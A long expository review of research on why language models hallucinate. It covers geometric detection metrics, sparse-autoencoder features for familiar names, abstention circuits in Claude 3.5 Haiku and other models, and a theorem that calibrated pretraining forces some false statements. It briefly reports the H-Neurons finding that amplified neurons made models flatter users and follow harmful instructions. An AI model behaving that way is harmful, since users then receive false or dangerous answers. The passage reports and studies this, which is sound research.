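| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.57 | not reported | not reported | 0.94 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.70 | not reported | not reported | 0.94 |

Cherukuri and Varshney expect clear basins for questions with one right answer and overlapping basins for summaries and common misconceptions. A text has many acceptable summaries, so the activations for good and bad ones both spread out. A misconception is something the model has learned, so retrieving it looks like retrieving a fact.

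The four smaller models roughly fit this pattern, but the two largest reverse it, doing well on misconceptions and poorly on HaluEval. Their figures are less certain because their samples were smaller. A formula in the theory also implies that activations for correct answers should vary more, relative to those for hallucinated ones, as the number of acceptable answers grows. The measured ratio instead falls, from 4.55 on HaluEval questions to 1.45 on summaries, which allow more acceptable answers, for Llama 3.2 1B.

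The perfect scores may reflect differences in wording between the true and false answers, which were included in the prompts for both question sets. One reason to suspect this is that Llama 3.2 1B reached 1.00 on MuSiQue at its first layer, when it had hardly begun to process the text.

The evidence that pushing activations towards a basin causes hallucination is weak too, because Cherukuri and Varshney took the probability of hallucination from a classifier trained on the activations. A classifier that has learned where hallucinated examples lie will give a higher probability to anything moved there, whether or not the model's answer becomes false. They also steered models during text generation, on five prompts, but reported the result as the same kind of probability.

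The two basin theories are more compatible than they seem, since a model that retrieves no learned fact might well drift towards a default state. But to establish that the default basin causes hallucination, researchers would have to show that the model's internal states fall into it on real questions, and that keeping them out makes the answers more accurate.

### Busier activations for worse inputs

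In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to count how many features were active at each layer of a model as its input made less sense. In Pythia-160m, a very small language model, shuffling a text word by word activated 81 more features on average at the ninth layer. Shuffling it in blocks of 30 words had a smaller effect.

Suresh and colleagues found the same pattern in an image model when they shuffled patches of pictures. Even pure noise activated features with recognisable themes, and adding some of these features to the activations for an ordinary picture made the model label the picture to match. They infer that models impose familiar concepts on inputs that don't contain them. But an autoencoder trained on normal text may also need more features to reconstruct activations unlike those it was trained on, in which case the extra features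 would partly reflect the autoencoder rather than the model.

In a test of the link with hallucination, Gemma 2B-IT summarised 1,006 articles, and a separate program scored each summary for unfaithfulness from 0 to 1. The features active while Gemma read an article explained about 27% of the variation in the scores of new summaries. They also predicted whether a summary would score above or below the median with 73% accuracy. Features from the eleventh layer were the most informative, while those from the eighteenth predicted no better than chance.

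Suresh and colleagues then switched off the ten features, out of 16,384, most closely linked to unfaithfulness. Among the worst quarter of the summaries, the average unfaithfulness score fell from 0.91 to 0.72. This is some evidence that the features contribute to the errors. But the effect may be smaller on new articles, because they chose the features using the same collection of articles and the scores of the worst summaries had more room to fall than to rise.

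This experiment used ordinary articles and a different model from those given shuffled inputs, so the experiments don't show that a confusing input causes hallucination by activating extra features. They also concern faithfulness to a supplied text. A model may still invent an answer to an obscure question such as "What does PGGB stand for?", even though the question isn't garbled.

### What geometric detectors respond to

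A geometric measurement that rises when a model hallucinates may be responding to something that often accompanies hallucination rather than to hallucination itself. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues tested this in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2025) by damaging correct answers in controlled ways. They started with templates such as "The answer to 'What is 46 × 53?' is 2438" for questions about multiplication, the dates of historical events, and how often a word appears. They then changed the number, added a word like "probably", swapped in a different question, repeated the answer with contradictory numbers, or cut the answer short.

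Llama 3.1 8B read the results, and they calculated three measurements at every layer:

1. The hidden score is (1/m) log det(HHᵀ), where H contains the activations for all m tokens. It measures the volume that these activations span and is large when they point in many different directions.
2. Matrix entropy is −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, where qᵢ is the share of the activations' total size that lies along direction i. It is large when the activations are spread evenly over many directions.
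3. The attention score measures how much each token draws on itself when the model combines information from the tokens so far.

These are the AUROCs for the most severe version of each fault, with all three subjects mixed together and the best layer chosen for each figure:

| Fault | Hidden score | Matrix entropy | Attention score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Hedged answer | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
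| Answer to a different question | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Contradictory repetitions | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Answer cut short | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

All three measurements are much better at detecting irrelevant answers than false ones, though falsehood is what matters for hallucination. An AUROC of 0.03 means the hidden score almost always ranks contradictory answers as less suspicious than the others. This is probably because repeated text adds few new directions, so the activations span a smaller volume per token.

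How well the hidden score detects wrong numbers also depends heavily on the subject, with an AUROC of 0.92 in multiplication but only 0.69 in history and 0.53 in counting. The score's typical value varies more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so no single threshold works for all subjects.

To get around this, Yeats and colleagues raised and lowered the number in each answer by 1, 2 and 5, measured these six variants as well, and calculated how far the original stood out from them. For the smallest errors, this raised the hidden score's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.96, so the activations did contain information about correctness that the differences between subjects had obscured. Such variants are easy to produce for numbers but would be harder to produce for a paragraph about a court case.

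The researchers wrote the answers, so the measurements describe how a model reacts to reading a false statement. The geometry accompanied the errors in this experiment but couldn't have caused them.

### The geometry of finished answers

Some geometric studies of hallucination use embeddings of the finished answer, computed by a separate model called a sentence encoder, instead of the language model's own activations. The embedding of "Sydney" is the same whether ChatGPT, Qwen or a person wrote it. It can't have caused a hallucination, because it is computed after the answer is written, but it may help to detect one.

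Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, uses such embeddings to predict which errors are detectable. The taxonomy depends on the "plausibility region" of a question, which contains the embeddings of all answers with suitable vocabulary, names and sentence structure. It has three types:

1. Unfaithfulness: the answer ignores a supplied document and stays closer to the question than to the document.
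2. Confabulation: the answer falls outside the plausibility region, for instance because it describes an invented institution.
3. Factual error within the frame: the answer is false but lies inside the region.

Marín uses "confabulation" more narrowly than usual. If a model invents a birthday, the wrong date looks just like a right one, so Marín would class it as a factual error within the frame.

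For unfaithfulness, Marín proposes the Semantic Grounding Index:

SGI = θ(r, q) / θ(r, c)

θ(r, q) is the angle between the embeddings of the response and the question, and θ(r, c) is the angle between the embeddings of the response and the supplied context. If the response is 60° from the question and 40° from the context, the index is 1.5, which suggests that the response drew on the context, while a value below 1 suggests that it didn't.

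For confabulation there is the Directional Grounding Index:

Γ = δ(q, r) · μ

δ(q, r) is the direction from the question's embedding to the response's, and μ is the average of these directions over a set of verified answers. Both have length 1, so Γ is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the response departs from the question in exactly the usual direction, and 0 if it departs at a right angle.

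Neither index should be able to detect a factual error within the frame. Marín's example is the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Encoders learn to place texts that are used in similar ways close together, whether or not the texts are true. Since "Sydney" and "Canberra" fit the question equally well, Marín predicts that the step from the question to "Sydney" is statistically indistinguishable from the step to "Canberra". Marín calls this a working hypothesis, and the paper doesn't measure this pair of cities.

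Marín tests the hypothesis on TruthfulQA, which pairs true answers with common misconceptions. Γ did no better than chance (AUROC 0.535) when Marín kept the test answers out of the average direction. But cosine similarity between question and answer scored 0.365, so false answers tended to be closer to the question. Reversing that ranking would give 0.635, which is better than chance. A classifier trained on the embeddings reached 0.731. Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers are longer and more cautious. This is plausible, but a test with answers matched for length and tone would be more convincing.

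Even if the prediction holds for encoders, it may not hold for a language model's activations. Marks and Tegmark found that the activations for true and false statements of the same form were separated in the larger LLaMA-2 models. But Cheang and colleagues found that errors like "Chicago" for Obama's birthplace lay among the correct answers in the activations too.

Marín also gives reason to doubt results based on HaluEval, whose false answers were written by ChatGPT on instruction. For comparison, one person answered 212 questions from memory without knowing the answers. The right answer was closer to the question than the false one in 88% to 97% of HaluEval pairs, depending on the encoder, but in only 69% to 78% of pairs using that person's answers. A detector can apparently do well on HaluEval by recognising text that was deliberately written to be false. This may also partly explain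 the near-perfect HaluEval scores of Cherukuri and Varshney's smaller models.

Ricco, Onofri and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations*, put 200 questions about recurring events, 150 times each, to ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers. Among answers to the same question, correct ones tended to form tighter clusters than wrong ones. The two groups were only slightly separated, with the average distance between a correct and a wrong answer 1.13 times the average distance within the groups.

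Ricco and colleagues then used the grades to find the single direction that best separated the two groups, and along it the ratio rose to 7.26. Most of this increase comes from fitting the direction to the grades, and a good fit is easy to find with 384 numbers per answer and at most 150 answers per question. In a fairer test, they fitted the direction on two thirds of the answers and classified the rest with 87% accuracy. But they fitted a new direction for every question. If a question has one right answer, the correct responses all name the same thing, so a classifier can succeed by recognising that name.

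Ricco and colleagues conclude that hallucinations come mainly from failures of retrieval, not lack of knowledge. Their questions can't support such a general conclusion, because they kept only those that a model had answered correctly more than once. Even for these questions, some of the right answers may have been lucky, since a model that is guessing has many chances to be right in 150 attempts.

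## How a model decides internally to answer or to abstain

When Kazei steered Qwen towards abstention, the steering mainly determined the first word of the reply. Other researchers have studied the earlier steps in the computation that lead a model to answer or abstain. They test the steering claim more thoroughly by changing individual features, attention heads (the parts of a layer that copy information from one token to another) and feed-forward layers (the parts that process each token's list of numbers separately), and observing how the output changes.

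### Features for familiar names

Whether a model recognizes the name in a question is one clue to whether it can answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this recognition in Google's Gemma 2 models. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and had the model complete facts about each, such as who directed *12 Angry Men*. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

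They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that are active on the last token of unknown names but not of known ones, or the reverse. They scored each feature by subtracting one share from the other, so a feature active on 80% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.75 as an unknown-name feature. To avoid features that work for only one type of name, such as cities, they chose the feature whose lowest score across the four types was highest. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the best known-name feature is active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the best unknown-name feature is active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

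Adding the unknown-name feature to the activations made Gemma's chat version abstain on nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Adding the known-name feature reduced abstentions only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, when it would otherwise have abstained. All these effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

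The unknown-name feature also seems to interfere with recall. When Gemma answers a question about a song, certain attention heads copy facts from the end of the title to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. When Ferrando and colleagues added the unknown-name feature to a known name, the heads attended to that name less.

A model can also represent a lack of information and answer anyway. In ordinary text, one feature in an earlier Gemma model is active on sentences such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation." When the model answered instead of abstaining, the same feature separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

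### Abstention as the default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a fuller mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a replacement model that approximates Haiku's feed-forward layers with 30 million features, and mapped how these features promote or suppress one another. Because the replacement is imperfect, they treated each map as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the features in Haiku itself.

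If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku apologises and replies that it can't find a definitive record of him. Features related to sport push it to name a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighs them. Features active in any conversation between a user and the assistant turn on the "can't answer" group, so Haiku abstains by default.

Haiku answers "Basketball" to the question about Michael Jordan. His name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features while Haiku processed the question about Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed those features for the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

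Kazei's account of Qwen is nearly the opposite. It treats confabulation as the ordinary process of answering, and abstention as needing something extra to trigger it. If both accounts are right, Qwen confabulates for lack of that trigger, while Haiku does so because something wrongly switches abstention off.

### A familiar name and a missing fact

Haiku's mechanism can misfire on a familiar name. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Lindsey and colleagues reconstruct the error as follows:

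1. Karpathy's name activates several of the "known entity" and "known answer" features, though less strongly than Jordan's name did.
2. These features suppress the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features.
3. With abstention suppressed, Haiku produces a plausible title. Karpathy is known for work on deep learning, and this is one of the field's best-known papers.

On this account, recognising Karpathy's name is enough to suppress abstention, even if the model can't retrieve a paper he wrote. When the researchers tested this by suppressing the "known answer" features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and with enough suppression Haiku declined to answer. Haiku also abstained, without any intervention, when asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and co-author of the study. Activating the "known answer" features then made it invent one.

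The Karpathy error resembles those that Cheang and colleagues found hardest to detect, in which a model follows a strong but misleading association with a famous name. Haiku's default abstention protects it against errors about obscure names, but seems to protect it much less against this kind.

Some of the experiments didn't fit the account. For instance, activating the "unknown name" features didn't make Haiku abstain on the question about Jordan. The changes to the features also had to be large compared with their normal activity, so Lindsey and colleagues suspect they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present the successes. The Karpathy case therefore shows one way hallucination can happen, but not how often it happens that way.

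### Does the model use these features?

Adding a large vector to a model's activations can change its behaviour through routes that the model doesn't normally use. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the activations. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same Gemma features at the values they have on ordinary questions.

In one test, which they call installation, they record a feature's value on a question about an unknown name and copy it into a matched question about a known name. They then calculate how much of the normal difference in abstention the copied value reproduces:

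installation strength = (abstention rate with the copied value − rate without it) / (rate on unknown names − rate on known names)

Suppose a model abstains on 60% of questions about unknown names and 10% of questions about known names, a gap of 50 points. If copying the feature's value from unknown-name questions into known-name questions raises abstention on the latter from 10% to 15%, the strength is 5/50, or 0.1. A strength of 1 would mean that copying the value alone reproduced the whole gap. A second test, removal, copies the value from known-name questions into unknown-name questions and measures how much abstention falls.

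Pushing the unknown-name feature hard produced abstentions, as before, but setting it to values within its normal range barely changed the model's behaviour. Copying natural values of either feature reproduced only a small fraction of the normal difference. Gemma answers less accurately when a question uses a rare alias instead of the common name for the same thing, and copying the known-name feature's value from the common name to the alias didn't recover the lost accuracy. The tests were sensitive enough to detect an effect at natural values for a separate direction that governs the refusal of instructions.

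Che and Li also tried a broader representation, the average difference between activations for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, installing this direction had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one. Gemma showed the reverse. Neither result rules out that the model uses the direction. Removing it would change little if other parts of the model carry the same information, and installing it would do little if other parts have to act with it.

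Some evidence suggests that Gemma does normally rely on the unknown-name direction. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write along that direction, abstentions fell sharply. But this change is much broader than resetting one feature at one token, and it may have disturbed other information along the same direction. The safest conclusion is that familiarity features can control abstention, while Gemma's normal decision depends mostly on something else or on many parts at once. The same doubt applies to Haiku, where the changes also had to be unusually large.

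### The commit-abstain margin

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) work backwards from the model's output. They study "unsupported commitment", in which a model gives a substantive answer to an unanswerable question despite internal signs that it is unanswerable.

They divide the model's vocabulary into two sets. The abstention set has 17 tokens that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Sorry", "Cannot", "Unknown" and "I" (as in "I don't know"). The commitment set contains every other token. The commit-abstain margin for a question x is

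Δ(x) = (highest score in the commitment set) − (highest score in the abstention set)

Suppose the highest-scoring answering token is "Yes", with a score of 12, and the highest-scoring abstaining token is "Sorry", with a score of 9. The margin is then 3, and the model starts to answer. If the margin is negative, the model starts to abstain.

The margin can be divided among the parts of the model because the final activations are a sum of what every attention head and feed-forward layer has added. As in Ruscio and Thompson's selection margin, a token's score comes from multiplying its list of numbers by the final activations. Suppose the list for "Yes" is (3, 1) and the list for "Sorry" is (1, 2). The difference between them is (2, −1). A layer that adds (2, 1) to the activations contributes 2 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 3 to the margin, pushing it towards an answer. A head that adds (0, 2) contributes −2,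 pushing it towards abstention. Together they contribute 1, so the model answers. In full,

Δ(x) = κ(x) + v₁(x) + v₂(x) + … + v_K(x)

where v_k(x) is the contribution of component k and κ(x) covers terms that don't belong to any head or feed-forward layer. (The model also rescales its activations before scoring, and the calculation holds this rescaling fixed.)

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families, on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks:

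1. KUQ includes questions that nobody can answer definitively, such as unsolved research problems.
2. SQuAD 2.0 includes questions that a supplied passage seems to answer but doesn't.
3. MuSiQue has questions that require several documents, and the unanswerable ones are missing a document.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913 across models and benchmarks. It still favoured an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions. This share was 41% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model.

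The models also made the opposite mistake, favouring abstention on answerable questions, about as often. The Qwen model with the best result on unanswerable questions did this on 45% of the answerable ones. It favoured abstention more often than Gemma did, but did not consistently distinguish unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

### Finding the circuit

To find the components that matter to this decision, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate component an adjustable gate between 0 and 1. At 1 the component has its full effect, and at 0 it has none. Before fitting the gates, they narrowed each model to between 72 and 87 candidates whose contributions differed most between answerable and unanswerable questions. They then proceeded in three stages:

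1. They adjusted all the gates together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.
2. Starting from that result, they repeated the process with added pressure to open every gate. If a gate stayed closed, they classed its component as abstention-promoting.
3. Starting again from the first result, they applied pressure to close every gate. If a gate stayed open, they classed its component as commitment-promoting.

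Components that only followed the pressure were irrelevant. The researchers ran the procedure from ten random starting points and kept a component only if it received the same label in at least eight runs. These components form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. The circuit's contributions alone give the margin the right sign in 88% of cases. Doubling or quadrupling the number of candidate components in three models left the circuit almost unchanged, so it probably doesn't look small just because the candidates were limited in advance.

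The two labels are misleading, however, because they depend on whether a component contributes more to the margin on answerable or unanswerable questions, not on whether it pushes the model towards answering or abstaining. In an example from the paper, a component adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. The procedure labels it abstention-promoting, even though it pushes the model towards answering in both cases, and more strongly when the model should abstain.

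Removing the commitment-promoting components made the models abstain less often, although the components' name suggests the opposite effect. Of all test questions, 31.7% flipped from abstention to answering, and only 3.4% flipped the other way. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, with its AUROC falling by 0.17 on average. These components therefore seem to carry much of the information about whether a question is answerable.

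On average, the effect of removing the abstention-promoting components matches their name better, with 17.1% of questions flipping to answering and 7.8% to abstention. But much of this difference comes from Llama 3B and Phi-4 mini. In four of the ten models, more questions flipped to abstention than to answering.

### Early commitment and late correction

According to Nguyen and colleagues, the models commit to an answer early, and the later correction is often too weak to overturn it. The first 80% of the layers push the margin towards an answer, both on unanswerable questions the model ends up answering and on those where it rightly abstains. The margin then drops sharply when the model abstains. When the model answers, the margin keeps rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then falls too little or too late to prevent an answer.

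The early build-up occurs both when the model answers an unanswerable question and when it abstains, so it can't by itself explain why the model does one or the other. The difference appears in the last fifth of the layers. The order of the components is also less clear in some models. In the first 70% of the layers, components that promote commitment outnumber those that promote abstention by 2.5 to 1 on average, but by only 1.2 to 1 in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model.

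The researchers then amplified components of each type. The table shows the average error rates when they tripled the components' output:

| | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions not answered |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged models | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment-promoting components tripled | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention-promoting components tripled | 19.7% | 41.5% |

At this strength, the two types of components have effects of similar size in opposite directions. The abstention-promoting components appear weaker only under extreme amplification. Multiplying the output of commitment-promoting components by 1,000 nearly eliminated wrongful abstentions in most models, but doing the same to abstention-promoting components left most models answering unanswerable questions about as often as before.

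Nguyen and colleagues infer that abstention-promoting components can't guarantee abstention on their own. They reason that each layer rescales the activations it receives, so a component multiplied by 1,000 outweighs everything before it and shows its effect in isolation. But no ordinary question produces such activations, and Che and Li's results show that this kind of test can be misleading. The tripling experiment stays closer to normal conditions, and it doesn't support the claim that the correction is weak.

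### A policy that reads the circuit

The circuit also helps predict when a model should abstain. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to estimate, from the contributions of the circuit's components, whether a question is answerable. The model abstains if the estimate falls below a threshold. This policy made the right choice on 81.4% of test questions, a gain of 12.2 percentage points over abstaining whenever the margin is negative. The same number of randomly chosen components from outside the circuit gave almost no gain.

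Most of the improvement comes from fewer unnecessary abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7% of answerable questions. Half the test questions were unanswerable, so an overall accuracy of 81.4% implies that the policy still answered about 24.5% of those, down from 29.6%. A stricter threshold would reduce that figure but cause more unnecessary abstentions. At the threshold used, the policy improves helpfulness much more than it reduces hallucination.

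The gain also varied by benchmark, with accuracy rising by about 22 points on KUQ, 8 on SQuAD 2.0 and 7 on MuSiQue. Unsolved research problems are often worded differently from ordinary factual questions, so some of the gain on KUQ may come from the wording. The comparison included no prompt-feature baseline to test this. The policy kept an average advantage of 6.9 points on two benchmarks it wasn't trained on, which suggests that it doesn't depend entirely on the wording of the first three.

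HaMI, an existing detector that reads a model's full activations, reached an average accuracy of about 79%, not far below the policy's. Much of the gain is therefore possible without knowing the circuit. The policy is best understood as an efficient probe, and its success doesn't show that the circuit works as described.

### A failure of control or of knowledge?

Nguyen and colleagues call hallucination a failure of control rather than of knowledge. They mean that a model has internal information that a question is unanswerable, but this information doesn't determine whether the model answers. If they are right, using this information better could prevent many hallucinations without teaching the model anything new.

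Their main argument is that the activations must contain information about answerability because the margin separates answerable from unanswerable questions better than chance. This is true of the questions as a group, but not necessarily of each question that a model wrongly answers. The signal may be weak or absent in the 27% of unanswerable questions on which the margin favours an answer.

The policy gives better evidence because it identifies some of the questions that the margin gets wrong. Nguyen and colleagues describe two such cases, but neither is a clear hallucination. In one, Llama 3B was asked whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. It answered that data sharing and patient engagement can, which is at least plausible. In the other, Ministral 3B was given a passage about a Scottish election in which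 many of Labour's key figures had lost their seats, and was asked, "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" It replied that Labour's key figures did not return, which corrects the question's false premise. The method counts this as a failure because the reply doesn't begin with an abstention.

The circuit also fits the second case poorly. Its components gave a margin of −5.2, in favour of abstention, but the full margin was +1.4. Components outside the circuit must therefore have added about 6.6, which tipped the model towards answering.

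Reading only the first token causes further problems. The margin's sign agreed with the complete reply in 97.6% of cases, but it can miss replies that begin with an answer and then reverse. It would also be of little use for a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. Changing the list of abstention tokens hardly altered the circuit, but the list is fixed in advance and doesn't contain "As". A reply beginning "As of my knowledge cutoff", like most of Qwen3-1.7B's abstentions in Kazei's study, would therefore count as an answer.

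A more serious limit on the conclusion is that the benchmarks test questions that have no definite answer or that a supplied text doesn't answer. Most of the confabulations at issue in this debate concern questions that have an answer the model fails to give, such as "What does PGGB stand for?" Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions. The internal signs may differ, since wording alone can show that a question about the future is unanswerable, but not that the model doesn't know an obscure abbreviation. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a separate steering direction for each reason to abstain, covering ambiguous questions, knowledge limits and safety.

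The experiments are also limited by model size. The main ones used models of up to 14 billion parameters. The policy also helped two models of 27 and 35 billion parameters, but all of these are small by current standards.

Other studies also support a gap between what a model represents and what it does, but their evidence is similarly incomplete. *TRAPSBench* (2026) studies models that take images as well as text. Adding a direction to their activations could induce abstention, and subtracting it could induce confabulation. But under a standard prompt, adding it raised abstention only from 0% to 1%, so the direction alone wasn't enough. The study doesn't establish whether this direction produces abstention without intervention.

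*H-Neurons* (2025) suggests a different kind of control failure. Amplifying neurons (single units in the feed-forward layers) linked to hallucination also made models more likely to accept false premises, flatter users and follow harmful instructions. The paper interprets these neurons as representing a general tendency to comply. If so, a model may sometimes answer because it tends to give users what they ask for, even when it also represents the question as doubtful.

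"Control rather than knowledge" is too sharp a contrast for confabulation, which can involve failures of both. Haiku lacked a correct paper to name for Karpathy, or at least failed to retrieve one, and it gave a title anyway because its "can't answer" features were suppressed. Fixing either problem would have prevented the false answer.

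## Why next-word pretraining produces false statements

The first incentive claim is that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable unless the model abstains. It rests on a difference between predicting text, which pretraining rewards, and generating text, which chatbots use the model to do. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the difference with a sentence about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" helps people type such sentences. But if a program makes up sentences of this kind, nearly all of them will be false, however natural they sound.

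Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that predicts well enough will generate falsehoods about such facts at a certain minimum rate. Their proof covered only models that write without a prompt, and it did not consider models that can decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues removed both restrictions in a September 2025 preprint, and *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026. Their main idea is that any language model can also be used to classify statements as true or false.

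### Using a language model to classify statements

Suppose we want to sort a pile of plausible statements into true and false. One way is to calculate the probability that a language model gives to each statement, and to label the statement valid if the probability is above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues proved that a calibrated model that sorts badly must also generate falsehoods:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

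The symbols have these meanings:

1. V is the set of valid statements, and E is the set of errors, which are plausible but false. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each set.
2. err is the model's error rate, the probability that a statement it generates belongs to E.
3. err_iiv is the misclassification rate on an "is it valid?" test. Half of the test consists of valid statements, which turn up as often as they do in the training text. The other half consists of errors, all equally likely. The classifier labels a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
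4. δ is a calibration error. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

In a simple example, people write only two statements, Ann's birthday and Bob's birthday, equally often. A model has learned Ann's birthday and gives it a probability of 50%. It hasn't learned Bob's, so it spreads the other 50% evenly over 365 dates, or 0.1370% each. There are 2 valid statements and 2 × 364 = 728 errors, so the threshold is 1/728, or 0.1374%.

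The classifier labels all of Bob's dates as errors because they fall just below the threshold. Its only mistake is his real birthday, which makes up half of the valid statements and therefore a quarter of the test, so err_iiv is 0.25. |V|/|E| is 2/728, or about 0.003. δ is 0 because Ann's birthday, the only statement above the threshold, makes up half of both the training text and the model's output. By the theorem, the error rate is at least 2 × 0.25 − 0.003 = 0.497. The actual rate is 0.499, because half of the model's statements are about Bob and 364 out of 365 of those give a wrong date.

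### Why the theorem holds

The classifier can make two kinds of mistake, and the proof handles them separately.

Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the false statements it accepts. The |E| false statements share half of the test equally, so each makes up 1/(2|E|) of it. But the model generates each accepted false statement with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice that share. The model's total probability of generating a false statement above the threshold is therefore at least twice the share of the test that the classifier gets wrong there.

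Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the true statements it rejects. True statements make up half of the test, so the share of the training text below the threshold is twice the share of these mistakes. The share of the model's output below the threshold is the same to within δ. Very little of that output can be true, because there are at most |V| true statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, for a total of at most |V|/|E|. The rest must be false. Adding the results for statements above and below the threshold gives the theorem.

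The proof requires the model to be calibrated at a single probability threshold, and pretraining pushes it towards that. Suppose the model assigns probabilities above the threshold to 60% of the training text but only 50% of its own output. It could then predict the text better by raising all the probabilities above the threshold by the same factor and lowering the rest to compensate. Kalai and colleagues show that the gap between the two shares, δ (here 0.1), is exactly the rate at which the training loss would start to fall as that factor increased from 1. If no small adjustment would reduce the loss, and the model is flexible enough to make this one, δ must be zero.

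Some evidence suggests that pretrained models are calibrated. The preprint from OpenAI reproduces a chart showing that GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pretraining but less closely after reinforcement learning. But the chart measures calibration on multiple-choice questions, which, as Kalai and Vempala point out, is not the kind the theory uses. To estimate δ, one would compare the probabilities a model gives to samples of its training text with those it gives to its own output.

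The proof doesn't depend on models writing one word at a time, because any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as probabilities for each next word. Statistically, then, predicting word by word adds no errors of its own. Azaria and Mitchell did blame word-by-word writing for GPT-4's false statement about Pluto, and Kalai and Vempala accept that a real model's computational limits may leave it with no true way to finish a sentence.

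### Facts that occur only once

To apply the theorem, we need to know how often the classifier fails. Kalai and colleagues work this out for arbitrary facts, which follow no pattern. In their model, each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a list of possible answers, independently of every other question. The training data sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes "I don't know", which also counts as valid.

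A singleton is a question that the training data answers exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. Suppose that, of ten training examples, six give Einstein's birthday, two give Marie Curie's, and two, taken from obituaries, give the birthdays of two different people who are mentioned nowhere else. There are two singletons, so sr is 2/10.

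The singleton rate estimates the chance that the next example will be about somebody new, which statisticians call the missing mass. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. If you remove one of the ten examples at random, the person it describes will be absent from the other nine only if you removed one of the two obituaries, which happens 20% of the time. So the chance that the next example will be about somebody new is also roughly 20%.

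A model can't do better than guess about people missing from its training data. Kalai and colleagues make this exact in their proof by treating the missing birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training. This doesn't affect the result, because training can't depend on dates that aren't in the data. On average, then, any classifier is wrong about such a person half the time. This makes err_iiv at least about half the missing mass, and the factor of 2 in the first theorem raises the lower bound on the model's error rate to about the full missing mass.

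The full result holds with at least 99% probability, whatever the training method:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, ln is the natural logarithm, and min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers for any question. The fraction containing N allows for an unrepresentative sample, such as one with an unusual number of singletons.

Suppose a model trains on 100 million examples that each give somebody's birthday, and 20 million of them are singletons. Then sr is 0.2. Each question has 364 wrong answers, so the second term is 2/364, or 0.0055. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.42, so the third term is (35 + 110.5)/10,000, or 0.0146. If the model is perfectly calibrated, its error rate is at least 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or 18.0%.

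Kalai and colleagues informally give the figure as at least 20% because they leave out the small terms. They also refer to 20% of birthday facts, although the theorem needs 20% of training examples. In the list of ten, two of the four people are singletons, which is half of the people but 20% of the examples, so the singleton rate is 20%.

The small terms grow quickly when there is less data. With a million examples and the same singleton rate, the minimum is 7.7%. With 100,000 examples, it is below zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

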